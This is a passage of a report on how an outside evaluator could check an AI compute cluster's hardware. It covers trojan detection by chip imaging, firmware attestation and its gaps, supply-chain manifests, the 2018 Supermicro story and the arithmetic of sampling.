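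The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers build most digital logic. Each chip differed from its file as if someone had added four cells where only filler belonged and replaced six others. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

The blue team worked from the back of each chip, where the transistors are closest to the surface. They milled and etched away the silicon, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and joined thousands of images into one. Software aligned the combined image with the layout file, cut out each cell, and compared it with another cell of the same type. It also checked the filler areas for vias, the tiny vertical connections used in working circuits.

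The chips came from four manufacturing generations, each named after a nominal feature size in nanometres (nm). Generations with smaller numbers are newer and have denser circuits.

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | Changes missed | Cells falsely flagged | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 0 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 53 |
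| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 | 3 | 360 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. An evaluator could manage the 517 false alarms by looking at each one. Dust and debris caused many of them. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the researchers say that a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, and they hope that a clean room, a better microscope and machine learning would catch the remaining changes.

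### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same pictures to find out whether better equipment would be enough. They measured how closely different types of cell resemble each other. For each type, they combined up to 50 examples to cancel out the noise, marked the position of every via, and compared the result with every other type that had the same width but did a different job. If *m* vias line up and *u* do not, the similarity is

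*s* = *m* / (*m* + *u*)

Two cells with 12 matching vias and 4 unmatched ones score 0.75. Two cells that score 1 have the same via pattern, so software that compares vias cannot tell them apart, no matter how sharp the image is.

The table gives the results for each chip. The last two columns compare the original study's false alarms for replaced cells with those from the new method.

| Generation | Average similarity | Pairs that score 1 | False alarms, Puschner and colleagues | False alarms, Dorschel and colleagues |
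|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 343 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. Its only weakness was too many false alarms at 65 nm, where bright spots in the images looked like vias. The analysis also took little computing power, running in roughly a day on a laptop for the 28 nm chip.

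But the perfect score overstates how well the method works, because the red team chose its replacements at random. A knowledgeable attacker would pick cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the most similar pairs, their method missed most swaps between pairs with identical via patterns. Nearly all of these pairs were logical opposites, meaning one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. A handful of such swaps was enough to defeat the access controls of an open-source processor, in a design the researchers did not manufacture.

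Dorschel and colleagues expect this to get worse on newer chips because tighter layouts are more regular, but that is uncertain. They had only one set of cells from each generation and found no steady trend from 90 nm to 40 nm. They limit their claim to this kind of image, and more expensive imaging that reveals doping might tell some of the pairs apart.

The vendor can fix much of this before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types that made up its five identical pairs, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the foundry could still use the banned cells, but they would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design. An evaluator could ask a vendor whether it had taken this step, but the step helps only with chips not yet designed.

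### Seeing through the back of a chip

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so this method can't certify a chip that will be put into use. Certain X-ray methods can map a chip's circuits without damage, but they need a particle accelerator the size of a building. According to Huang, mapping 20 cubic microns, a volume smaller than a speck of dust, takes about three hours.

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposed a much cheaper method. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light at wavelengths a little above 1,000 nm. Digital cameras can detect some of this light once someone removes the filter that normally blocks it. A lamp and a modified camera can therefore photograph the circuits through the back of a chip, even when the chip is soldered to a board. By 2024 Huang had built a machine that scanned chips automatically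 in seconds per square millimetre.

The wavelength limits how much detail the pictures can show. In Huang's first pictures, each pixel covered about 1.7 microns, while a typical gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 microns tall. On a 130 nm chip, the method has a reasonable chance of counting every gate. At 22 nm, it can show that a region contains no more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. On the most advanced chips, Huang expects that hundreds of gates could go unnoticed.

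Huang proposes combining infrared pictures with scan chains. A trojan needs extra circuitry to fake scan results, and the pictures limit how much extra circuitry there can be. The scan checks the fine wiring that the pictures cannot show. The combination has not yet had a public test like the one Puschner and colleagues ran, and it requires the vendor to share its test patterns.

Infrared imaging is more convincing for detecting hidden memory. Huang found in 2026 that even a basic home setup would reveal an extra memory block on a 22 nm chip, because even the smallest blocks are much larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve. He could not rule out that a foundry had added one row to an existing block. He estimates that inspection reduces the memory an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most.

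That chip, the Baochip-1x, is unusual because Huang had it packaged for inspection and at least part of its source design is public. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* describes it as the first production-ready chip built for non-destructive checking, due to appear in the badges of the DEF CON 34 hacker conference. The project shows how much easier inspection is when the chip's designer helps outsiders do it.

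### Has anyone found a real one?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone adding a malicious circuit to a commercial chip after its design was final. Hasan and colleagues write that many real attacks point to a growing threat from hardware trojans, but the only work they cite for this concerns the exploding pagers and walkie-talkies of 2024. Those attackers hid explosives in the devices, which shows that supply-chain sabotage happens, but the attack did not depend on a trojan in a chip. The unverified 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story was about an added chip, not an altered one.

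The closest confirmed cases involve undocumented features. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a hidden way into the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses. Its manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing a way around the chip's security but said the chip had an internal test facility, which it normally disabled before shipping. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the security company Quarkslab found that a single secret key opened every contactless card he tested that used a particular chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. The key worked as a backdoor, but this does not show why the company put it there.

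Both features seem to have come from the manufacturers' own designs, so a comparison with the layout file would have shown a match and missed them. The researchers found them by probing and measuring working chips. These methods do worst against a carefully hidden trojan, but they have the better record in practice.

The lack of confirmed trojans is only weak evidence that they are rare. Checking a chip's circuits is expensive, and Huang wrote in 2024 that, to a first approximation, "nobody even looks at the wires inside the chip". A government that found a trojan might also keep it secret. But attackers also have reasons to avoid trojans. A trojan is costly, takes months to manufacture and cannot be changed afterwards, and anyone who finds it has physical proof. Faulty firmware is common and gives attackers an easier way in.

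### What this means for an AI accelerator

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the type used at Colossus 2, each have 208 billion transistors on two large dies, or pieces of silicon. Each die is roughly 800 square millimetres, close to the maximum size that chipmaking machines can print. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of their 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would take nearly seven years to photograph both dies.

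Some laboratories have faster microscopes than Dorschel and colleagues used and could run several in parallel, so time alone would not stop a well-funded evaluator from examining a few accelerators. But Blackwell's features are much smaller than those of the chips in the study. The newest of those chips used a 28 nm process that entered mass production in 2011, while Blackwell uses a 4 nm-class process several generations later. No comparable public test has been done on a chip that dense. Even if the false-alarm rate achieved at 28 nm held up, every 100 million cells would produce about 6,200 false alarms.

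The package also contains eight stacks of memory beside NVIDIA's two dies. In the GB300's accelerators, each stack has 12 memory dies on top of a base die that controls them, for a total of 104 dies from a memory manufacturer. An evaluator would have to separate the dies in each stack to photograph them, and would also need the memory manufacturer's layout files.

Infrared light would pass through the backs of the two compute dies once the cooling equipment was removed. At a few seconds per square millimetre, scanning both would take an hour or two. The scan might reveal a large extra block or a substituted die, but a trojan of a few hundred gates could go undetected. In the memory stacks, the metal wiring in the upper dies would block the view of the dies below. Future accelerators may be even harder to inspect, because Intel and TSMC have developed processes that put power wiring on the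 back of the chip, where the infrared light has to enter.

Obtaining the layout file would probably be the biggest obstacle, because it contains the vendor's most valuable secrets and details of standard cells that the foundry shares only in confidence. Without it, an evaluator could compare several accelerators with each other, which might reveal one altered chip among clean ones but not a change the foundry had made to all of them. Electrical comparisons would be less reliable than usual because vendors routinely switch off defective sections of large dies, so genuine accelerators of the same model can have different sections working.

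Secrecy also limits functional testing. Hasan and colleagues relied on public documentation and a public design similar to the processors they were testing. NVIDIA does not fully document the instructions its accelerators run internally, and nobody has published a design that runs them.

An evaluator who suspects the foundry could therefore get useful evidence by dissecting a few accelerators, provided the vendor supplied the layout files. To apply that evidence to the rest of the cluster, the evaluator would need good reasons to think the other chips were the same. An evaluator who suspects the vendor would learn much less, because a chip that matches its layout could still contain a trojan that the vendor put in the design, and there is no proven way to find a well-hidden trojan in a design of this size.

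Some of the smaller chips in a server are better candidates for inspection. The AST2600, a widely used BMC chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, is a 28 nm design, the same generation as the newest chip Puschner and colleagues examined. Huang intends his infrared method mainly for small security chips that store keys, which can use older processes because they do not need much speed. Where a server has a separate root-of-trust chip of this kind, an evaluator could realistically compare it with its layout. If the root of trust is a block inside the accelerator or host processor, as Caliptra often is, inspecting it involves the same packaging and density problems as the rest of that chip.

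## Having machines report their own firmware

An evaluator can take apart only a few of a cluster's chips, and doing so doesn't reveal which firmware they were running. Attestation, in which each device signs a report of its own firmware, can cover every machine that supports it. But the reports come from hardware that the vendor designed and the cluster operator controls.

Attestation shows the evaluator which firmware version a device loaded. Secure boot only stops the device from loading firmware without a valid signature, so it may accept several versions that the vendor has signed, including old ones with known flaws. Attestation also requires more of the device, as Ruiloba Portilla points out, because it needs a private key that nobody can read, while secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite.

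### How a device builds its report

The process begins with the root of trust, often a small program in read-only memory. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) set out the general scheme in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which engineers usually call RFC 9334. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. In their example, the root of trust hashes the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running that. The kernel could do the same for an application, and no stage measures itself.

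Many devices combine the measurements into a single running record:

new record = *H*(old record, measurement)

The record starts at zero. If the bootloader, kernel and application have measurements *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃*, the record goes through three values:

*R₁* = *H*(0, *m₁*)

*R₂* = *H*(*R₁*, *m₂*)

*R₃* = *H*(*R₂*, *m₃*)

Suppose *H* is a toy hash function that multiplies the old record by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The table compares a normal start-up with one where somebody has altered the kernel, changing its measurement from 87 to 88.

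| Stage | Normal measurement | Normal record | Measurement with altered kernel | Record with altered kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 87 | 859 | 88 | 860 |
| Application | 655 | 284 | 655 | 315 |

The application is the same in both cases, but the final record differs because it depends on everything recorded earlier. The altered kernel can't remove its measurement, since the bootloader recorded it before the kernel started. But the kernel controls what goes into the record next, so it could enter a false measurement for the application. This would work with the toy function, because entering 624 instead of 655 brings the record back to 284. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for a real hash function such as SHA-384.

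Nothing measures the root of trust itself, so an altered root could record the expected values whatever the device had loaded. Birkholz and colleagues describe roots of trust as the components that somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for because the device produces no evidence about them.

### Signing the report and preventing replay

To request a report, the evaluator's software sends the device a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. The device signs the final record together with the nonce *n*:

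*s* = Sign(device's private key, *R₃*, *n*)

The software then checks that the signature was made with a key the manufacturer has certified, that *n* is the number it sent, and that *R₃* equals the reference value. Devices often also send the individual measurements, so an evaluator can see which stage caused a mismatch.

Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could save a good report, install different firmware and keep sending the saved copy. The nonce prevents this only if the evaluator chooses it. NVIDIA's command for collecting reports from one of its switch trays makes the nonce optional, and the tray's BMC generates one if the user leaves it out. An evaluator who accepted a nonce from the operator's BMC couldn't rule out that the report was old.

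A fresh nonce shows when the device signed the report, but not when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues warn that some values may date from start-up, long before the request. Training servers can run for weeks without restarting. If an attacker used a software flaw to change a running program during that time, the start-up record would still look normal.

### Who does what in RFC 9334

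RFC 9334 divides attestation into roles, which help show whom the evaluator is trusting. The table applies the main roles to a cluster of NVIDIA machines.

| Role | Job | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | An accelerator, network card or other device |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device and its key | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | NVIDIA |
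| Verifier | Judges the report against a policy | The evaluator, the operator or a vendor's online service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A customer, regulator or treaty partner |

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* confirms that the company is both the endorser and the reference value provider for its networking products. NVIDIA also fills both roles for its accelerators. It generates the reference values when it builds the firmware and driver, signs these values, and hosts them online.

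Vendors also offer to be the verifier. For a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA accelerator, Intel describes two verification services that are independent of each other, but each company runs the one that checks its own product. An outside evaluator would want to run its own verifier and set its own policy.

The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the verifier issues a signed result that the device can show to anyone until it expires. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the device's report to the verifier and waits for the result. A certificate for a whole cluster would work like a passport, which is convenient but gradually goes out of date. Repeated background checks would suit a regulator who expects frequent firmware changes.

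### The main building blocks

The oldest widely used building block is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a small separate chip that holds running records and signs them. It relies on other components to take the measurements and send it the values, so its report is only as reliable as the firmware that starts first.

DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, suits devices too small or cheap to have a TPM. The device begins with a built-in secret and combines it with a hash of the next program:

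next secret = *F*(current secret, *H*(next program))

*F* is a one-way function, so the next program can't compute the earlier secret. The device derives its signing keys from these secrets. If someone alters a program, the device derives different keys, and the certificate that the previous stage issues for them contains the altered program's hash. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* recommends including every property of the program that affects security, because a hash of the code alone would miss a dangerous setting.

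SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a standard protocol for collecting reports inside a server. Typically the BMC sends requests and the other components answer. The requests NVIDIA (2025) lists include those for a device's certificates, for proof that it holds the matching key, and for its measurements.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into a larger chip, combines several of these techniques. Under its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the larger chip sends Caliptra measurements of the code and settings it loads. Caliptra stores them and uses DICE to produce keys that can sign SPDM reports. CHIPS Alliance considers a root of trust inside the main chip much harder for someone with physical access to defeat than a separate one on the circuit board. But the specification doesn't cover security at the factory, where the manufacturer sets each device's secret,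 so an evaluator would need other evidence that the factory is secure.

NVIDIA's accelerators have their own root of trust. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that each GPU has a key fused into the silicon and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU's report covers the firmware stored on the card, the firmware that the driver loads at start-up, hardware settings, and some details of the GPU's current state. It also includes signed data whose contents NVIDIA keeps secret. The verification software reduces this report to a short list of results. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, one of them is a success or failure value for whether the measurements match.

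### Which parts of an AI server can attest

Vendors' documents show good coverage of the most powerful components and little or none of some smaller ones.

| Part | Can it attest? | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin accelerators | Yes | Firmware, hardware settings and some running state |
| BMC, processor start-up firmware, programmable logic (FPGA) and NVSwitch chips in a GB200 switch tray | Yes, through separate root-of-trust chips | The stored firmware, and the root-of-trust chips' own firmware |
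| Operating system of that switch tray | Partly, through a TPM | Bootloaders and some start-up settings |
| ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 network cards | Yes | Card firmware |
| BlueField-3 data processing units | Yes | The main processor and network firmware, with a separate report for its own BMC |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | Yes | Chip firmware |
| CPLD, a simpler programmable chip in the switch tray | Not on NVIDIA's list | Nothing listed |
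| Drives | Depends on the model | Drive firmware, where supported |
| Power supplies and cooling controllers | Not on NVIDIA's lists | Nothing listed |

For example, the switch tray, which connects the accelerators in a rack, has five root-of-trust chips that send their reports to the BMC. Each chip measures both stored copies of the firmware it protects. An evaluator can collect those five reports from the BMC or through the tray's operating system, but the TPM's report is available only through the operating system. NVIDIA's firmware inventory for its switch BMC includes a CPLD that doesn't appear in the GB200 tray's attestation table. This omission matters because such chips can control power and start-up signals.

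A device can also support attestation before its vendor publishes reference values to check its reports against. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip among the parts that support SPDM, but NVIDIA names only the ConnectX cards and BlueField-3 as networking devices with reference values on its public service. The format of those values follows a draft standard that may still change.

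For drives, an evaluator depends on each manufacturer. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation on the project, lists drives, processors and accelerators among its targets, so coverage may improve as companies adopt the design. Adoption won't help with drives already installed.

Attesting each part separately still doesn't produce a report on the whole rack. NVIDIA makes most of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and advertises attestation and rack-wide data protection for it, but the work of treating dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one trusted system is unfinished. In a June conference talk on that work, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described problems including inconsistent implementations by different companies and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

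### What a valid report leaves out

When every check passes, the evaluator has good evidence that a genuine device recently signed a report listing approved firmware. The checks catch ordinary counterfeits, which have no certified key, and machines that missed an update. An outside attacker with neither the vendor's keys nor physical access would find the report hard to forge.

A valid report doesn't show that the approved firmware is secure. The AMI software that let attackers bypass a BMC's login was genuine, so a server running it could have passed attestation until someone removed that version from the approved list.

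The report also does not cover hardware trojans, because the root of trust hashes firmware files but does not examine the circuits that run them.

Measurement labels can mislead people about what a report covers. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they modified part of the GPU driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the host processor. An evaluator who wanted to check the driver would need a separate report from the host.

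Verifiers may not check everything a device reports. For example, NVIDIA tells them to ignore measurements from the switch tray that have no reference value. This is sensible for serial numbers, which differ on every device, and for fields no longer in use. Still, an outside evaluator should find out what each of these values means before agreeing to ignore it.

An extra device is harder still to detect. A hidden chip with no attestation feature would send no report, and neighbouring chips' reports might not mention it. The evaluator may also receive reports only through a central collector. In the switch tray, the BMC gathers the reports from the root-of-trust chips, and the evaluator's software never contacts those chips directly. A compromised BMC couldn't forge the other chips' signatures, but it could leave a component off the list, and the evaluator would need an independent list of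 parts to notice.

A genuine report could come from the wrong machine. Nertney and Gilson list this among the unsolved problems, saying that separate components need to be bound together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a genuine device elsewhere answers in place of the one under inspection. The nonce doesn't prevent this because the answer is fresh. The evaluator needs to tie each key to a particular physical device, and the reference values can't do that because they are the same for every device of a given model.

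### When a good machine fails

Harmless changes can make attestation fail. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that customers can keep using the card. According to NVIDIA, this repair changes the hardware measurements and can cause attestation to fail with certain driver versions. The company says these failures are not a security vulnerability. That is probably right, but an evaluator investigating NVIDIA would have to rely on NVIDIA itself to say which mismatches to excuse.

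Updates can also cause mismatches. NVIDIA supplies a single set of reference values for the two switch chips in a tray because they should run the same firmware, but they may briefly differ during an update. The reference values for the tray's BMC and FPGA also come as a pair, so updating only one of those parts can leave the tray without a matching set.

At a site with 440,000 accelerators, a false failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce 440 false failures in every full check. An evaluator might have little time for anything else if they investigated them all, but could miss a real attack if they dismissed them as routine. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong result could condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and that large AI systems have almost no spare capacity. It also stresses that attestation has no effect on security if the results are logged but nobody reads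 them. A certificate would need a rule, agreed in advance, for handling machines that fail.

### Relying on the vendor's keys and values

Attestation adds little to an evaluator's confidence in a vendor. NVIDIA, for example, certifies its devices' keys, writes most of their firmware and supplies the reference values, so its machines would pass every check even if it had shipped altered firmware. It could also build a root of trust that reported whatever NVIDIA wanted.

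The public reference values offer a small safeguard. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* describes how anyone can download values for GPU, network card and switch firmware. Evaluators at different sites can confirm that they all received the same values, which makes it harder for the vendor to prepare special firmware for a single customer. But according to NVIDIA's privacy notice, its service collects users' IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, so an evaluator who used it would reveal to NVIDIA which machines it was checking.

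The security firm CENSUS, an outside evaluator, published a test of how much it could verify for itself in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). It examined virtual machines on Google's cloud that combined Intel processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and used processor features meant to protect their contents from the cloud company. CENSUS obtained valid reports from both components. It also built its own system image, calculated one of the measurements in advance, and found that the reported value matched exactly. A value calculated this way is the best kind of reference value because it comes from the evaluator's own work.

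CENSUS could verify less of the layers underneath. It could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's start-up firmware with a tool from Google, but part of that firmware's source code was closed. It could not independently verify the lowest firmware components, on which the rest depended. It also noted that Intel could certify new attestation keys on its own authority, and advised users to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on Intel's verdict. That protects against a mistaken verdict but wouldn't protect against a false report signed with a key that Intel had chosen to certify.

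An evaluator can reduce this dependence by keeping its own list of trusted device keys. Birkholz and colleagues describe this option, where the verifier trusts particular devices after a security analysis instead of everything the manufacturer vouches for. The vendor then couldn't introduce a new device without the evaluator's knowledge. But the evaluator would have to collect a key from every device, and would still rely on the vendor's design for how those devices measure firmware and sign the results.

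### What physical access changes

In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could undermine the keys and protections behind some attestation reports. The affected products include Intel and AMD server processors that many data centres use.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Findings from earlier that year applied to the third generation. Intel says its protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view of SEV-SNP, its technology for protecting virtual machines, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD does not plan a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a separate finding by KU Leuven and other universities.

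AMD responded differently to another attack. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD considered this attack out of scope too, but released updates in December 2025 for processors including the EPYC 7003 and 8004 series. A vendor can evidently improve security in some cases without promising to resist physical attacks in general.

The problem extends to accelerators that depend on these processors. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying their work also "breaks GPU attestation", because NVIDIA's scheme relies on a protected virtual machine on the host. They describe a weakness on the processor's side that does not involve reading the key inside the GPU.

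This affects some AI servers more directly than others. NVIDIA's DGX B300 uses Xeon 6 processors, one of the families Intel lists. The GB200 and GB300 racks at Colossus 2 use NVIDIA's own host processors, which the Intel and AMD notices don't cover. Their absence from those notices isn't evidence that they would withstand similar attacks.

Intel and AMD can reasonably exclude physical attacks when the main threat is a remote intruder. A customer renting machines from a large cloud company may also accept the exclusion, since the company guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with servers. But KU Leuven reported that even limited access to a motherboard was enough to defeat leading protections, so the customer relies on the company's guards and staff as well as the processor.

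The exclusion makes attestation much less useful when the cluster operator is the suspect. The operator owns the machines, can keep them for years and can practise on spare ones unobserved. If it obtained the private key from one genuine device, it could sign any report it chose, and the evaluator would see a certified key, the correct nonce and the expected measurements. Vendors can cancel a stolen key's certificate, and NVIDIA runs a service for checking whether a certificate is still valid, but someone first has to discover the theft.

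Components differ in how well they resist attack, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a result about one processor applies to every device in the server. Even Caliptra is designed to withstand only some physical attacks, excluding any that involve opening the chip's package. A determined operator, or the government behind it, might have the equipment to do that.

An evaluator who suspects the operator therefore needs evidence about who has touched the machines. Aarne proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on access to the data centre. The cameras and controls would have to be working before the machines arrived, because a camera installed later can't show whether somebody copied a key before then.

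## Tracing parts and choosing which machines to test

To find out what happened to a machine before it reached the data centre, an evaluator needs records of each part's path from the factory to the rack. The evaluator also uses those records as the list from which to pick a few machines for closer tests.

### From factory to rack

The oldest kind of record is a serial number. The manufacturer gives each part a unique number, often with a lot number that identifies the production run, and the buyer checks both on delivery. This catches mix-ups and careless counterfeits, but anyone can copy a number or move a sticker to another part.

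A signed manifest is harder to fake. The manufacturer lists the components of a finished server, ties the list to a secret key held inside that server, and signs the list. The buyer can check the server against the list before using it, a step called acceptance testing.

The fullest public demonstration comes from NIST. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe a system that they built with manufacturers including Dell, HP, Intel and Seagate and tried on laptops, three models of server and three hard drives. The Dell server works like this:

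1. After assembly, the factory records the server's components. The server's BMC creates a private key, and Dell signs a certificate that links the key to the list of components.
2. On delivery, the customer runs a Dell program that needs no internet connection. It checks Dell's signature and sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer.
3. If both checks succeed, the program takes a new inventory and compares it with the list. A missing or swapped component shows up as a mismatch.

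Intel's manifests also list lot numbers and where the parts came from. Seagate's drives have their own certified keys, so each can prove its identity and sign a report of its firmware. Diamond and colleagues describe nothing similar for memory modules or power supplies. The tools apparently accept whatever identity those parts report, so a substitute that reported the original's serial number would probably pass.

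Repairs also complicate the record, because a server with a new part no longer matches its manifest. For the Dell server, Dell's technicians create a new manifest and Dell signs it. For some of the laptops, the owner issues a signed supplement that lists the changes. This works for a company protecting itself from outsiders, but a cluster operator under suspicion could use a supplement to approve a part it had swapped for bad reasons.

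### What NIST left out

The NIST team excluded any protection that a customer can't verify electronically, which ruled out ordinary seals on crates and server cases. The project's closest equivalent was a sensor in HP's laptops that locks the machine if someone removes the cover. A physical seal could help protect a server in transit, but only if it is hard to copy and the inspector can confirm that it is the original. It also provides no evidence of what happened to the server before someone applied it.

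The published lists of scanned components cover motherboards, processors, memory, drives, power supplies and network devices, but not accelerators, which an AI server's manifest would have to include. Diamond and colleagues also left signed reference values for firmware to future work.

Their failure tests were fairly undemanding. They gave the Intel tools a manifest and then a certificate from a different machine, changed a virtual machine's simulated hardware, and took the cover off a laptop. The system detected the problem each time. But they acknowledge that this was not a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers, and they report no trial with a counterfeit or altered part. The project is good evidence that a buyer can automate these checks, but much weaker evidence about how hard the checks are to fool.

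Manifests are also too coarse to reveal some changes. They list a motherboard as a single item, so if someone soldered an extra chip onto it before the factory took its inventory, every entry would still be correct.

### The 2018 Bloomberg story

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted chips in this way on motherboards made by Supermicro. According to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018), the story alleged an attack on 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon, and relied on 17 anonymous sources from the US government and the affected companies. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2018) described the alleged chips as the size of a grain of rice.

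The companies denied it in unusual detail. Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips in any server and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. It guessed that the reporters had confused the story with an infected driver it found on one Supermicro server in 2016. Amazon said that it had never found modified hardware in its data centres, and that Bloomberg had not seen the security report Amazon had commissioned. Bloomberg stood by its reporting (Fortune, 2018). The technology writer John Gruber (2018) wrote that either the story was significantly wrong, at least about Apple and Amazon, or both companies had issued blatantly false denials.

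Supermicro then hired an outside firm to inspect its products. In a letter to customers that December, Supermicro (2018) said the firm had tested "a representative sample" of motherboards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in the article and boards bought by companies the article named. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, reported that the firm was Nardello & Co and that it had also examined software and design files.

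Supermicro's letter did not disclose how many boards the firm tested or who chose them. Engadget (2018) pointed out that somebody could have put chips on specific units rather than whole batches. Without knowing how many boards the firm tested and how they were chosen, a reader can't estimate how likely it would have been to test one of those units.

In February 2021 Bloomberg published a longer story that repeated and widened its claims, and Supermicro again rejected them. Nobody seems to have publicly produced one of the alleged chips.

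That absence is strong evidence against the broad version of the story. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) thought such an attack plausible but doubted that it had happened, because someone would have published a photograph if spies had planted the chips on a large scale. He also noted easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor into such equipment. The lack of a photograph is much weaker evidence against a version in which only a few boards went to chosen customers. Outsiders had no suspect boards to examine and no investigation reports to read, so they mostly had to decide whom to believe.

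### What a sample can show

One of Bloomberg's reporters said on television that, as he understood it, Apple had found the chips through a random spot check of some problematic servers. Apple called this completely untrue. An evaluator can still calculate the chance that a spot check would find an altered machine.

Suppose somebody has altered a fraction *p* of the machines, and the evaluator picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of being an unaltered machine, so the chance that the sample includes at least one altered machine is

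*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the machines are altered, a sample of 299 gives

*P* = 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%

If 1% of a cluster's machines are compromised, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the cluster has 20,000 machines or 440,000. But 1% of the accelerators at Colossus 2 is 4,400, and an attacker who wants to steal a model might need only one compromised server, which a sample of 299 would probably miss.

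The formula treats every pick as independent, as if the evaluator could pick the same machine twice. That makes little difference in a small sample, but it matters when the evaluator has to test a large part of the cluster. If exactly *k* of *N* machines are altered and the evaluator picks *n* different ones, the chance of including at least one is approximately

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ

The table uses this version for a cluster of 100,000 machines.

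| Altered machines | Share of the cluster | Machines to test for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

Sampling is therefore better at detecting widespread changes than rare ones. If ten machines have been altered, the evaluator has to test more than a quarter of the cluster, and if only one has, the evaluator has to test nearly all of it.

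Including an altered machine isn't enough if the test then fails to notice the alteration. If the test detects it with probability *s*, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and a test that works half the time (*s* = 50%), the evaluator must test 598 machines, twice as many as before. If *s* were 70%, the rate Puschner and colleagues got with an electron microscope on their 28 nm chip, the evaluator would need to test 427.

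That calculation assumes that the test succeeds or fails independently on each machine, which is often untrue. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attacker used a kind of change that the microscope can't reveal. If so, the test would miss every altered chip. The chance of detection therefore can't exceed 70%, however many chips the evaluator destroys.

When 299 machines pass a perfect test, the evaluator can say that the sample had at least a 95% chance of catching an alteration affecting 1% of the cluster or more. The probability that the cluster is clean is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely an attack was in the first place, which the evaluator can't learn from the sample.

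### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula applies only if the evaluator, not the operator, chooses the machines at random from a complete list. The NCSC had the final say over which Huawei products HCSEC examined, but Huawei supplied the units, so those tests could not support such a calculation about the equipment in British networks.

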